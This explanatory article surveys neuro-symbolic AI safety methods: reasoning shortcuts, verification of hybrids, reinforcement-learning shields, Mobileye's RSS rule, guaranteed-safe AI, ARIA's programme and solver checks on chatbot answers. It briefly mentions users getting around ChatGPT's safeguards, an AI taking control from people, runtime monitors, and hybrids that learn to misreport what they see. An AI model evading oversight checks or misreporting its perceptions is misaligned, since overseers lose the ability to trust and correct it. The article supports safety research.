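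The hybrids were easier to attack on leaves and spoken words, where people know the categories but have no exact operation like addition to supply. In the dot task, Richards and colleagues plotted the hybrid's concepts and found a reasoning shortcut like those Marconato and colleagues describe. The network switched one reported dot on and off to indicate its answer instead of tracing the line. The hybrid was as accurate as the plain network on clean images, so its accuracy didn't reveal the problem, but the researchers could find it because the concepts were readable.

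Noise mostly affects perception, so a better network may help more than better rules. *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* (Stein, Velingker and colleagues, 2025) compared hybrids trained for one task with large general-purpose models that, without extra training, identified concepts and passed them to a program. On sums of five clean digits, the trained hybrid was more accurate. With noise too faint to make the digits harder to see, it was less accurate than the general-purpose model. Stein and colleagues think the trained networks had memorised peculiarities of their datasets. In one example, an ambiguous digit looked more like a 1 but was labelled 2, and the trained network read it as a 2.

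### Proving that small changes are harmless

Tests cover only the disturbances that researchers think to try. Formal verification aims to prove that no change up to a certain size can alter a system's answer. *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification* (Manginas, Manginas and colleagues, 2025) extended it to hybrids that use probabilistic logic.

The method starts with a range for the brightness of each pixel and calculates the resulting range for each concept, and then for the output. Suppose that small changes to an image could put the probability of a red light anywhere from 0.85 to 0.95, and the probability of a pedestrian anywhere from 0.1 to 0.3. If the two are independent, the probability of "stop" ranges from 1 − 0.15 × 0.9 = 0.865, when both probabilities are at their lowest, to 1 − 0.05 × 0.7 = 0.965, when both are at their highest. The car will therefore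 choose "stop" under any of these small changes.

With n concepts, an exact calculation may have to check all 2ⁿ combinations of lowest and highest values. Manginas and colleagues avoid this by calculating a range at each step of the rule's circuit. For the stop rule, the circuit adds r, the probability of a red light, to (1 − r) × q, where q is the probability of a pedestrian. Here r ranges from 0.85 to 0.95, and (1 − r) × q ranges from 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005 to 0.15 × 0.3 = 0.045, so the total ranges from 0.855 to 0.995. This is wider than the exact range because the method lets r be high in one term and low in the other. The exact range always lies inside the calculated one, so any proof is valid, but the method sometimes fails to prove things that are true.

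Manginas and colleagues first tried this on sums of handwritten digits, allowing each pixel to change by up to 0.001. They certified 90.6% of sums of two digits and 76.7% of sums of five digits. The exact calculation for the rule took far longer and certified only slightly more of the sums of five digits, 78.3%. Small errors add up here, as they do in a robot's plan, because the rules of addition don't correct a misread digit. The figures are close to what one would expect if each digit independently had a 95% chance of passing.

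The second test used dashcam footage. One network detected red lights and cars ahead, and another selected whether to brake or accelerate. The rules required braking for either hazard, and the researchers checked whether the networks' outputs would probably still satisfy the rules after any small change to the image. The researchers used the rules only to check the outputs, not to correct them.

| Largest change to each pixel | Images certified |
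|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 96.8% |
| 0.00005 | 92.7% |
| 0.0001 | 82.6% |
| 0.0005 | 6.2% |
| 0.001 | 0% |

If brightness runs from 0 to 1, as is usual, even the largest of these changes is about a quarter of the smallest step in an ordinary digital image. The networks may withstand much larger changes. The calculated ranges widen as they pass through a large network, so an image without a certificate hasn't necessarily failed. Manginas and colleagues suggest training networks in ways that make them easier to verify. At present, the method can guarantee results for a hybrid like this one only when the changes are far smaller than those caused by rain or a dirty lens.

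### New combinations of familiar things

People who understand "red light" and "pedestrian" separately know what to do the first time they see both together. The ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts is called compositional generalization. The stop rule has this ability because it is defined for all four combinations, including any missing from the training images. The network that detects the concepts may still make mistakes in an unfamiliar scene.

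Early hybrids gave some grounds for optimism. In Neural Logic Machines, a network learns rule-like operations on objects and their relations. According to Marra and colleagues, these systems learned tasks such as sorting from small examples and then handled larger ones. Neural-symbolic visual question answering, from 2018, translates a picture into a symbolic description and reasons over that to answer questions. *Grounding vs. Compositionality* (Shahid and Rothe, 2026) credits it with strong compositional abilities but notes that its symbolic part can make it hard to train the whole system together.

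Neural networks without symbolic components have long struggled with unfamiliar combinations of familiar parts. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) mentions networks that were trained on sentences with "hedgehog" only as the subject and often made errors when it was the object. The paper finds that networks do represent information as combinations of parts, but suggests that they may do so only for combinations that appeared in training. In experiments on images, *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) reports that accuracy fell by 27% to 95% on unseen combinations, though networks did better when training included a greater variety of concepts. It also shows that a network whose internal representation has a simple linear structure can generalise perfectly after training on just two combinations for each concept. Networks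 can therefore learn to handle new combinations without explicit rules, but this depends on their training data and how they represent their inputs.

Shahid and Rothe tested whether a hybrid that recognises its symbols will also combine them correctly. They compared two versions of Logic Tensor Networks on picture puzzles such as sudoku. One went from the image to the solution in a single step. The other adjusted its solution over several rounds to fit the rules better, and its training rewarded progress in every round. Both recognised about 95% of the digits they had trained on.

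| Test | Single step | Several rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Digits not seen in training | 8% | 62% |
| New arithmetic rules | 22% | 52% |
| Harder puzzles that need longer reasoning | 4% | 36% |

In the first test, neither version could name the new digits. But the version with several rounds still represented a 7 differently from an 8, which was enough to apply the rule that all the digits in a row must differ. The experiment shows that symbols and rules don't guarantee this kind of generalization, and even the better version failed on nearly two-thirds of the harder puzzles. Shahid and Rothe didn't include a plain network, so their results can't show how much the rules helped.

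A system can also keep obeying its rules while becoming much less accurate. *Neuro-Symbolic Hierarchical Intention Anticipation in Human Behavior* (2026) describes a hybrid system that watches part of an activity and predicts the person's goal. A strict filter removes goals that the system's rules exclude. On new combinations in an artificial dataset, the system's accuracy fell by about 24 percentage points, but it never predicted an excluded goal.

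### When the rules are wrong

In all these tests, it matters whether the rules are right for the new situation. The stop rule allows the car to stop only for a red light or a pedestrian, so it is too strict when a fallen tree blocks the road. Suppose the training data labels images of fallen trees "stop". A hybrid that strictly enforces the rule can fit these labels only by reporting a red light or a pedestrian that isn't there. The car might then stop correctly for trees but record each one as a pedestrian. If its developers had trained it on accurate concept labels, it would report a clear road and drive into the tree.

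Stein and colleagues found real cases of this. In one task, a system reads a short story and works out how two people in it are related. For one story, the program couldn't derive the answer from the correct facts. The general-purpose model, using the same program, reported those facts and got the answer wrong, while the trained hybrid got it right by falsely reporting that Benjamin was Timothy's son. Among the questions that only the trained hybrid got right, it had the facts right in none of the cases in the family task and in 14% of those in a task about pictures of simple objects. Some of these errors were ordinary shortcuts rather than the result of faulty programs. The figures cover only questions where the two systems disagreed, so they don't show how often the trained hybrid misreports facts in general.

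The decision tree for the leaf task came from a plant database and identified species by the edge, shape and texture of their leaves. These features are often hard to make out in a photograph. The researchers showed people the cases that only the trained hybrid had got right. These people judged the hybrid wrong about the leaf's edge 59% of the time and about its shape 60% of the time, though they often disagreed with one another.

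Richards and colleagues' rules for animals and vehicles have a similar weakness. They distinguish a deer from a horse only by its antlers, and a cat from a dog only by its retractable claws. If the network correctly detected no antlers on a female deer, the program would classify the deer as a horse. This may be one reason the hybrid was less accurate than the plain network on that task, though the researchers didn't test that explanation.

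Marra and colleagues warn that incorrect or overly strict constraints may make a system perform worse, and they consider how strongly to enforce a rule a central question. Enough examples can outweigh a wrong rule if the rule is only a penalty during training, but not if the system strictly enforces it. A hybrid that learns to misreport what it sees is harder to predict, because someone who knew the stop rule would expect the car to hit the tree, and might be wrong. A hybrid that correctly reports what it sees gets more of these cases wrong, but its engineers can see that the fault is in the rules.

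## Can a rule-checking layer keep a system's actions safe?

The stop rule applies to one decision at a time. That isn't enough for a car heading towards a cliff, because the car has to start braking well before it reaches the edge. A layer that keeps a system safe therefore has to work out what each action could lead to. Researchers call such a layer a shield if it blocks or replaces actions that would violate a specification.

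In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) designed shields for reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more reward. Trying actions can be dangerous, since a robot might learn to avoid stairs only after falling down them. A penalty for falling discourages the robot from falling again, but a shield can stop it from falling in the first place. Marra and colleagues add that this matters for software too, because a program without a robot body can still affect the world.

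### How to compute a shield

Engineers supply a safety specification and a model of the environment, which lists what could happen after each action. The model can be rough, as long as it leaves out nothing that can really happen. A program then does the rest:

1. It removes every state that violates the specification.
2. It removes every state in which each available action could lead to a removed state, and repeats this until there is nothing more to remove. The states that are left form the safe set, W.
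3. For each state s in W, it lists the safe actions:

safe(s) = { a : next(s, a, e) is in W for every possible event e }

Here a is an action, e is anything the environment might do, and next(s, a, e) is the resulting state.

Suppose a robot moves around a floor with two rows and four columns, A to D. Column D is lava. The robot can move one square north, south, east or west, and it stays where it is if it hits an outer wall. After each move, a gust of wind may push it one more square east. The floor steps down from B2 to C2, and the robot can't climb back up.

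C2 isn't lava, but the robot can't go west from there, and after any other move it could end up in lava. The program therefore removes C2 as well as column D. Every other square has at least one safe move:

| Square | Safe moves |
|---|---|
| A1 | north, south, east, west |
| A2 | north, south, west |
| B1 | north, west |
| B2 | north, west |
| C1 | west |

Moving south from B1 can't take the robot directly into lava, even with a gust. The shield still blocks the move because a gust would leave the robot in C2. Anyone who trusts the model can predict that the robot will never enter the lava, but not which route it will take.

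Alshiekh and colleagues describe two ways to use this list. The shield can offer the learner only the safe actions, or it can let the learner choose freely and replace an unsafe choice with a safe one. Either way, the shield blocks an action only if, according to its model, it couldn't guarantee safety afterwards.

The paper's running example is a water tank. The level must stay above 0 and below 100 litres, and the inlet valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds. Up to 2 litres flow in each second while the valve is open, and up to 1 litre flows out. The shield enforces two thresholds that the engineers didn't write into the specification. It prevents the valve from opening above 93 litres, since three seconds of inflow could raise the level from 94 to 100. When the tank runs low, it keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres.

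### The first experiments

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on several simulated tasks.

| Task | What the shield had to prevent | Time to compute it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot on a 9 × 9 grid | Crashes, and more than two steps in a row on a bomb | 2 seconds | Only unshielded robots had negative rewards |
| Robot on a 15 × 9 grid | Crashes into walls or a moving opponent | 0.6 seconds | The same |
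| Car driving round a block | Crashes into walls | 2 seconds | The shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded one still crashed at the end of training |
| Submarine video game | Running out of oxygen, and surfacing too early | Not given | No violations, and no change in performance |
| Water tank | Overflow, running dry, and switching the valve too soon | Under 1 second | Both kinds of learner found the best policy, the shielded ones sooner |

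The shields reduced reward little or not at all here, and often sped up learning. How corrections were reported to the learner affected the results. On the larger grid, only one shielded version found the best path. It ranked three actions at each step, so that the shield could choose the highest-ranked safe one, and it received no penalty when the shield overrode it.

The shield also has to stay on after training. If the learner gets the reward for the safe action that replaced its unsafe choice, training doesn't discourage the unsafe choice.

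These tasks were easy in one important respect, because the shields were given accurate information. The grid shields had an exact model of the grid. In the submarine game, the learner saw only the screen, but the shield read the depth, the oxygen and the number of rescued divers directly from the simulator. The experiments show that a shield works when its information is correct, but they don't test the perception errors that affect other hybrids.

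### Rare dangers and the price of caution

A strict shield blocks any action that could break a safety rule, even if the chance is one in a million. Suppose the wind blows after 10% of moves and the robot wants to get from B1 to C1. Going east would take it there in one move 90% of the time and into the lava the other 10%. The strict shield blocks this move, so the robot has to keep bumping into the north wall until a gust carries it to C1, which takes ten moves on average. On a real road, where almost anything is possible, a strict shield might leave a car with no permitted action.

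In 2020 Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues described probabilistic shields, which allow some risk. For each action, such a shield can calculate the probability of ever reaching the lava if the robot makes the safest possible moves afterwards, and then block actions whose risk is above a chosen threshold. The safest move from C2 is north, with a 10% risk. Moving south from B1 leads to C2 only if there is a gust, so its risk is 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. A 5% threshold would allow that move but still block moving east from B1.

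But a limit on each action doesn't limit the total risk. If the robot took the 1% risk 100 times, its chance of ending up in the lava would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%. The designers also need a fallback for states like C2, where every action exceeds the threshold.

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) demonstrates probabilistic shields in two small grid worlds, one with lava and a slippery floor and the other with an adversary that tries to catch the agent. It compares several thresholds with unshielded training, averaging five runs for each. The software writes a model of the environment automatically and computes the shield once, before training starts. Generating the model automatically removes much of the work, but it is possible only because the environment is itself a program, so it cannot be done for a real street.

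The other drawback of a shield is the computation it requires. On a 15 × 9 grid, a robot can be in any of 135 squares. With one moving opponent there are 135² = 18,225 combinations of positions, and with five there are about six trillion. Engineers can avoid much of this computation by leaving irrelevant details out of the model. For example, the shield for the simulated car needed to know only which side of the car was within 60 pixels of a wall. Marra and colleagues warn that the computation required can still rise steeply when a shield has to look further ahead.

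Researchers are also trying to relax the assumption that someone can supply a model. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites work on shields for agents that observe only part of their surroundings and for environments with unknown dynamics. When the dynamics are unknown, the model has to come from data, so it may contain mistakes.

### A rule for following another car

The best-known safety rules for self-driving cars come from Mobileye, a company that makes driving technology. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) argued that testing alone could never show that such cars were safe enough. Human drivers in the United States have about one fatal accident per million hours. If the public wanted cars a thousand times safer, a company would need to test them for about a billion hours, or 30 billion miles,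 and start again whenever it changed the driving software. A simulator wouldn't solve the problem, because the company would have to prove that the simulated drivers reacted to the new software as real ones would.

Their alternative is a set of explicit rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). It doesn't promise that a car will never be in an accident, because a car hemmed in on a motorway can't stop others from hitting it. The aim is that the car never causes one. The first rule is not to hit anyone from behind, and for two cars going the same way it requires a gap of at least

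d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + a ρ)² / (2 b_min) − v_f² / (2 b_max)

or zero if the result is negative.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| v_r | Speed of the rear car | 20 m/s (72 km/h) |
| v_f | Speed of the front car | 20 m/s |
| ρ | Time the rear car takes to respond | 0.5 s |
| a | Greatest acceleration of the rear car during that time | 2 m/s² |
| b_min | Least braking by the rear car afterwards | 4 m/s² |
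| b_max | Greatest braking by the front car | 8 m/s² |

The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it starts to brake, which is 10 + 0.25 = 10.25 m. By then it could be going 21 m/s, so it needs another 21²/8 = 55.1 m to stop. The front car stops in 20²/16 = 25 m. The gap therefore has to be about 10.25 + 55.1 − 25 = 40.4 m.

If the gap becomes too small, the rear car may keep accelerating at up to a during the response time, but must then brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car following this rule will never hit the car in front, as long as the front car doesn't brake harder than b_max or reverse. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) verifies the safety of the RSS model for motion along the road using KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine continuous motion with discrete decisions.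 It also translates the model into Python code in a way that preserves the proof.

The rule does not depend on how the car chooses its actions. A learned network could drive, with the rule as a shield that makes the car brake. People who know the formula can predict that the car will respond when the measured gap falls below the limit, even if they do not know how the network works.

### A correct rule with the wrong numbers

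The proof applies to the true gap and speeds, but the car has only measurements. Suppose its sensors measure a gap of 41 m when the true gap is 36 m. The program calculates that 40.4 m is enough, so it does not intervene. If the front car then brakes at 8 m/s² and the rear car does only the minimum the rule requires, the rear car will hit the front car at about 21 km/h, even though the program applied the formula correctly.

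Errors in the other quantities have similar effects. In every row after the first, a car that keeps a gap of only 40.4 m could crash.

| What is really the case | Gap needed |
|---|---|
| Everything is as assumed | 40.4 m |
| The front car is going at 18 m/s, not 20 | 45.1 m |
| The front car brakes at 10 m/s², not 8 | 45.4 m |
| The rear car takes 1 s to respond, not 0.5 | 56.5 m |
| The rear car can brake at only 3 m/s² on a wet road | 58.8 m |

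Engineers can allow for errors of a known size. If the measured gap may be up to 2 m too long and the front car's measured speed up to 1 m/s too high, the car behind can use the worst values in its calculation and keep a measured gap of 44.8 m. But no margin helps if the sensors miss the front car altogether.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose that at least two independent systems detect every object. If each made a dangerous mistake once in 30,000 hours, both would do so in the same hour about once in 900 million hours. A company could then test each system separately, with around 100,000 hours of recorded driving instead of a billion. The calculation depends on the systems failing independently.

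Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a very high b_max makes the assumptions safer but the driving more timid. In the extreme case, the car treats every vehicle ahead as if it were standing still, which in this example requires a gap of 65.4 m. They want regulators to set these values, because setting them means deciding what drivers may reasonably expect of each other.

A specification can also differ from what people want. A car that obeyed a rule against ever affecting another driver's speed could hardly change lanes in heavy traffic. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore require their rules to allow useful driving and to match human judgements of blame. For example, a car that rolls backwards down a hill into the one behind it should be responsible for the crash. Even so, a passenger who hears that a car is "proved safe" may expect no accidents at all, which the proof doesn't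 guarantee.

### Guarantees for AI in general

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose similar guarantees for much more capable systems. Their co-authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The proposal has three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
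- A verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

RSS fits this pattern, with its equations of motion as the world model. The AI system can remain a network that nobody understands, because the verifier may check its outputs one by one.

Like Mobileye's engineers, Dalrymple and colleagues think tests are not enough. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release. The researchers find hope in the history of bridge building. About a quarter of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, but better engineering theory later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade.

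Writing the specification is routine for a drone that must stay inside a certain region, but much harder for a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on who follows it and on many facts about their circumstances, so the specification would need an extremely detailed world model. Dalrymple and colleagues grade specifications from level 0, where there is none, to level 7, which would include everything people might want in every context. The following-distance rule would probably belong at level 3, where people write rules for limited properties that are fairly easy to formalise.

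At level 4, the specification is written in logic but uses trained networks to recognise human concepts such as "harm". This avoids having to define those concepts, but the networks may learn the wrong meaning, just as a driving network can learn to report pedestrians as red lights. A system could then provably avoid everything its network classifies as harm and still hurt people.

### Is the world too complicated to model?

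Dalrymple and colleagues discuss the objection that no world model could ever be accurate enough, and give three replies.

The first suggestion is to build the uncertainty into the guarantee. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a plan proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Long plans therefore need a very accurate model. With ε at one in a thousand, the guarantee for 1,000 steps is only 37%, and raising it to 99% would require ε to be about one in 100,000. Someone also has to justify the value of ε, which is difficult for situations nobody has seen before.

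Their second reply is that an AI system could take control from people only if it could reliably carry out complicated plans. That would require an accurate model of the world, and if such a model is possible, people could use one to check the system. But a system can succeed with a model that covers only what its own plan requires, while a safety model has to cover every relevant side effect and be something people can audit. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both readable and highly accurate. They suggest specifying a range of things people might do and proving safety for all of them. RSS does this when it allows for any braking up to b_max, and it faces the same trade-off between a range that is too narrow and one that makes the system too cautious.

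The third reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This seems right, and it is an advantage over a test result, whose assumptions are easy to overlook. Engineers can argue about whether 8 m/s² is a sensible limit because it appears in the formula. But they may not be able to write down all the assumptions that matter for a general-purpose assistant.

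### ARIA's change of course

The largest attempt to apply these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple was its first director. The original 2024 plan was to show that advanced AI could do useful work under mathematical guarantees, and so build support for deploying powerful AI only behind a verified "gatekeeper". According to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025), nine teams received funding to develop guarantees for safety-critical uses.

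The plan has since changed substantially. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that AI companies' models had improved faster than he expected, and that he now thought they would soon acquire many of the skills the programme had intended to develop in specialised systems. ARIA therefore cancelled its work on those systems. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan she published as director in May 2026, Nora Ammann reports that the £18 million set aside for that work went to software tools for modelling and proof instead. She also writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

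According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the agency dropped a planned second round of funding for physical systems such as energy grids, although existing projects will run to completion. The programme now focuses on cybersecurity, where eight projects share £22 million to test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. It is due to end in late 2027.

ARIA's stated reasons are the speed of AI progress and the urgency of defending against AI-assisted attacks, not a failure of the original idea. Even so, this method is much easier to apply to software, because a program's code is available in full and engineers can state exactly what a firewall must block. In an earlier DARPA programme, verified components also withstood expert attackers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. The harder claim, that guarantees can cover AI acting in the open world,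 remains largely untested.

Ammann expects AI to take over much of the work of finding proofs. People would then have to concentrate on the specifications and assumptions, since a proof checker can't check whether these are right.

### When an assumption fails

In Alshiekh and colleagues' method, the shield stops restricting the robot once an event occurs that the model excludes. Suppose the robot is in A1 and moves north into the wall, and a double gust, which the model treats as impossible, blows it to C1. The calculation counts this as a win for the shield, because the shield guarantees safety only in a world that fits the model. From then on, the shield permits every action, including moving east into the lava. The mathematics is sound, but an engineer would want the robot to act more cautiously.

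Ammann's plan includes monitors that compare incoming observations with the model and raise an alarm when they disagree. It also describes systems in which a simpler backup controller can take over. Such a monitor could detect the double gust. It might not detect a car that the sensors never reported, since the remaining observations could fit the model perfectly, and it cannot detect a harm that the specification omits. The guarantee therefore depends on the sensors, the model and the specification all being right, and only some failures of the sensors or the model give any warning.

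## Do solvers and proof checkers make language models reliable?

Guarantees require a specification written in logic, and until recently only trained people could write one. Language models can now translate ordinary sentences into a formal language, a step researchers call formalization. A program called a solver then does the reasoning by working out whether a set of logical statements can all be true together. In mathematics, a proof checker tests whether every step of a finished proof follows from the earlier ones.

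*Neurosymbolic Clinical Trial Matching via LLM-Driven Abduction and Logical Verification* (2026) describes a standard pipeline for deciding whether a patient can join a clinical trial:

1. A language model translates the trial's criteria and the patient's notes into logic. "Adults only" might become Age ≥ 18, and a note about a 52-year-old becomes Age = 52.
2. A solver called Z3 checks whether all these statements can be true together. Here they can, so the patient is eligible.
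3. If Z3 can't process the translation, the program sends the error message back to the language model, which tries again.

The third step catches missing brackets and other errors of form. A well-formed translation with the wrong meaning goes straight through.

### A refund policy

Suppose a shop's policy reads: "To get a refund, return the item within 30 days, unless the item is defective." The shop means that the time limit doesn't apply to defective items, so the correct formalization is

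refund ⇔ (days ≤ 30 ∨ defective)

A language model might instead take "unless" to exclude defective items from refunds:

refund ⇔ (days ≤ 30 ∧ ¬defective)

This is wrong but not absurd, because "unless" often does work like that, as in "you may park here unless the sign is lit".

A customer brings back a defective kettle after 45 days, and the shop's chatbot promises her a refund. To check the promise, the solver takes the policy and the facts, adds the opposite of the promise ("no refund"), and searches for a way to make them all true. Under the correct formula, the search fails because "no refund" requires that the kettle is not defective, which contradicts the facts. The promise therefore follows from the policy. Under the wrong formula, the solver still makes no mistake, but the same kind of search proves that she gets nothing.

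| Item | Correct formula | Wrong formula |
|---|---|---|
| Working, after 10 days | refund | refund |
| Working, after 45 days | no refund | no refund |
| Defective, after 10 days | refund | no refund |
| Defective, after 45 days | refund | no refund |

Someone who tested the wrong formula only on working items would find nothing wrong with it.

Some mistranslations are worse because they let a solver prove anything. *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors* (2026) reports a manual check of 108 formalized steps from proofs about computer programs. One kind of error was formalizing an instruction that increases x by one as x = x + 1. This is a normal line of code, but as a statement of logic it is false for every number, so a solver that assumes it can prove any conclusion. Another was omitting a condition that the proof had already established. The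 paper argues that such errors slow its system down without making its results wrong. A verifier can check the final result against the program code because code is already formal, but a refund policy in English has no formal original to check against.

### What "99%" measures

Pan and colleagues introduced Logic-LM, an early system of this kind, in 2023. It translates the background facts and the question together, can use several logical languages, and revises translations that cause errors. Amazon has since turned the idea into a public service for checking chatbots. An, Bayless and colleagues call this service ARc in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*.

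ARc uses language models to translate a company's policy document once, and staff can inspect and correct the translation before anyone uses it. For each chatbot answer, three language models then separately translate the question and answer into premises and a conclusion. A solver compares these translations, and by default ARc gives a verdict only if all three agree. It certifies an answer as valid only if the conclusion follows from the policy and the premises.

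In one of An and colleagues' examples, the solver caught a wrong chatbot answer that two Claude models from 2025 accepted. A visitor over 65 has $35.40 and wants to enter a park in the low season. The obvious calculation gives a price of $35.75, so the chatbot answers that the money isn't enough. But the park also sells credits at a discount, and with 15 of them the visit costs $35.34. The solver found this exception because it searches for any situation that fits the policy and makes the claim false.

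In All Things Distributed's *A chat with Byron Cook on automated reasoning and trust* (2026), Cook, who works on ARc at Amazon, claims that it "can verify accuracy by up to 99%". A customer might take this to mean that 99% of certified answers are right, or that ARc can certify 99% of right answers. An and colleagues measured something else, which they call soundness:

soundness = 1 − (wrong answers certified as valid) / (all answers checked)

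Researchers tested ARc on 563 answers to questions about policy documents. Of these answers, 377 were valid. Most of the other 186 were valid answers that the researchers had made invalid, for instance by removing a necessary condition. Nobody corrected the translated policies by hand. ARc checked each answer three times, which gave 1,689 decisions. It certified 179 answers, 10 of them wrongly, so its soundness was 1 − 10/1,689 = 99.4%.

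The soundness score includes, in ARc's favour, all 1,510 decisions in which it certified nothing. A checker that never certified anything would score 100%, and one that certified everything would still score 67%. Of the answers ARc certified, 94.4% were valid, but it certified only 14.9% of all valid answers.

An and colleagues acknowledge that their measure rewards abstention, and they report the other figures next to it. They chose it because a company with thousands of daily conversations wants to know how often a request will lead to a wrong approval. A customer who receives a certified answer needs to know the share of certified answers that are correct, which was 94.4% in the test. That share depends on how accurate the chatbot is. If ARc certified right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the test, 98.7% of its certificates would be correct for a chatbot that gave wrong answers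 10% of the time, and 89% for one that was wrong half the time.

### Fewer answers, fewer mistakes

A system abstains when it declines to give an answer it can't confirm. Abstaining lowers coverage, the share of cases in which users get an answer, but makes the answers they do get more reliable. An and colleagues' results show how much coverage a system can lose in exchange for that reliability. The table includes LINC, another system that translates problems into logic, and language models that judge answers without a solver.

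| Method | Valid answers certified, of 1,131 | Other answers certified, of 558 | Share of certificates that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARc, one translation | 317 | 27 | 7.8% |
| ARc, two of three translations agree | 191 | 14 | 6.8% |
| ARc, all three agree | 169 | 10 | 5.6% |
| LINC | 75 | 1 | 1.3% |
| Logic-LM | 210 | 33 | 13.6% |
| Language model as judge, three votes agree | 366 | 30 | 7.6% |
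| Language model as judge, longer reasoning | 622 | 49 | 7.3% |

When ARc required all three translations to agree, it avoided 17 wrong certificates but lost 148 correct ones. LINC made one mistake but failed to formalize 696 of the 1,689 cases, and Logic-LM failed on 1,149.

ARc's advantage over the language-model judges is less clear than the soundness figures suggest. The judge with longer reasoning certified more than three times as many valid answers as ARc, and its certificates were only slightly more likely to be wrong. A stricter judge that approved only the clearest answers might have matched ARc, but the researchers didn't compare the methods at equal coverage. The error counts are also small. Each answer was checked three times, so ARc's 10 errors could involve as few as four different answers. ARc's clearer advantage is that it returns the formulas and policy rules behind a verdict,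 so an auditor can look for the mistake.

Whether the trade is worth making depends on what happens to the answers ARc doesn't certify. A chatbot can pass them to a human employee or use ARc's feedback to revise them. In a test on real policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of certified answers from 9% to 46%. The test doesn't show that all the new certificates were correct, because ARc itself judged the revised answers. If ARc had the wrong refund formula, its feedback would lead the chatbot to withdraw a correct promise about the defective kettle. ARc did reject most invented answers. For 14 questions that the documents didn't answer, it approved one revised answer after up to ten rounds, while a panel of language-model judges approved nine and three other methods each approved all 14.

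### Checking the translation

Comparing several translations reveals a mistake only if the translators don't all make it. An and colleagues also tried human correction on Ryanair's refund policy. The policy begins by ruling out refunds for passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated, and lists exceptions further down. The automatic translation turned the general statement into a rule without exceptions. If the airline had refused to let a passenger board, one rule then implied a refund and another excluded it. ARc reported the contradiction and the two rules that caused it, so a person could repair them. It wouldn't flag the shop's wrong formula this way, because that formula doesn't contradict anything.

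Correcting the policy took several hours. On 62 test cases, ARc then certified 20 of the 44 valid answers, up from 11, and its wrong certificates fell from two to none. Only about a third of the cases were new, since the researchers had used others while making corrections. Some problems were in the document itself. It offers refunds for delays of at least five hours but doesn't specify whether passengers who took the delayed flight qualify, which no translator can settle without asking the airline.

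*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) proposes an automatic test. A language model formalizes a rule, translates the formula back into English, and formalizes that English again. A formal tool then checks whether the two formulas are equivalent. In trials on two Texas legal codes with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, rules that still failed after attempted repairs showed 1.4 to 2.5 times as much drift in meaning as rules that passed. A failure is therefore a useful warning, but passing is weaker evidence that a formula is faithful to the rule. The shop's wrong formula, for example, would become something like "refunds are available within 30 days for items that are not defective". A shop manager who read that sentence would notice the mistake at once, but a model would easily turn it back into the same wrong formula, so the formula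 would pass the test.

Other systems check reasoning in smaller pieces, so that one bad translation doesn't ruin the whole result. *VeriCoT* (2025) formalizes a language model's reasoning step by step. If its formal vocabulary lacks a term that a step needs, it adds one and tries again, and if the step still can't be translated after three rounds, it marks the step as untranslatable. *Prove What You Can* (2026) has a language model propose many short derivations and keeps those that a theorem prover accepts. Both can report partial success, whereas a system that translates the whole problem at once might produce no result.

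### Plans

Researchers who test planning usually don't have to formalize the problem, because they start from formal descriptions of the actions. A checker such as VAL can use these descriptions to verify that each action in a proposed plan is possible and that the plan reaches the goal.

*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) argues that language models can't reliably plan or check their own plans, but are good at suggesting them. In the LLM-Modulo design, a language model proposes a plan and a set of critics examines it. Some critics check correctness, and others may judge style. If a correctness critic rejects the plan, a controller sends the objections back to the model for another attempt. Every plan the system returns is correct according to the critics' description of the world, however poor the language model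 is. But the system finds a plan only if the model eventually proposes a good one. In an early test with VAL, a plan checker, the system solved 82% of problems about rearranging stacks of blocks within 15 rounds, but only about 10% when the researchers disguised the same puzzle with misleading names.

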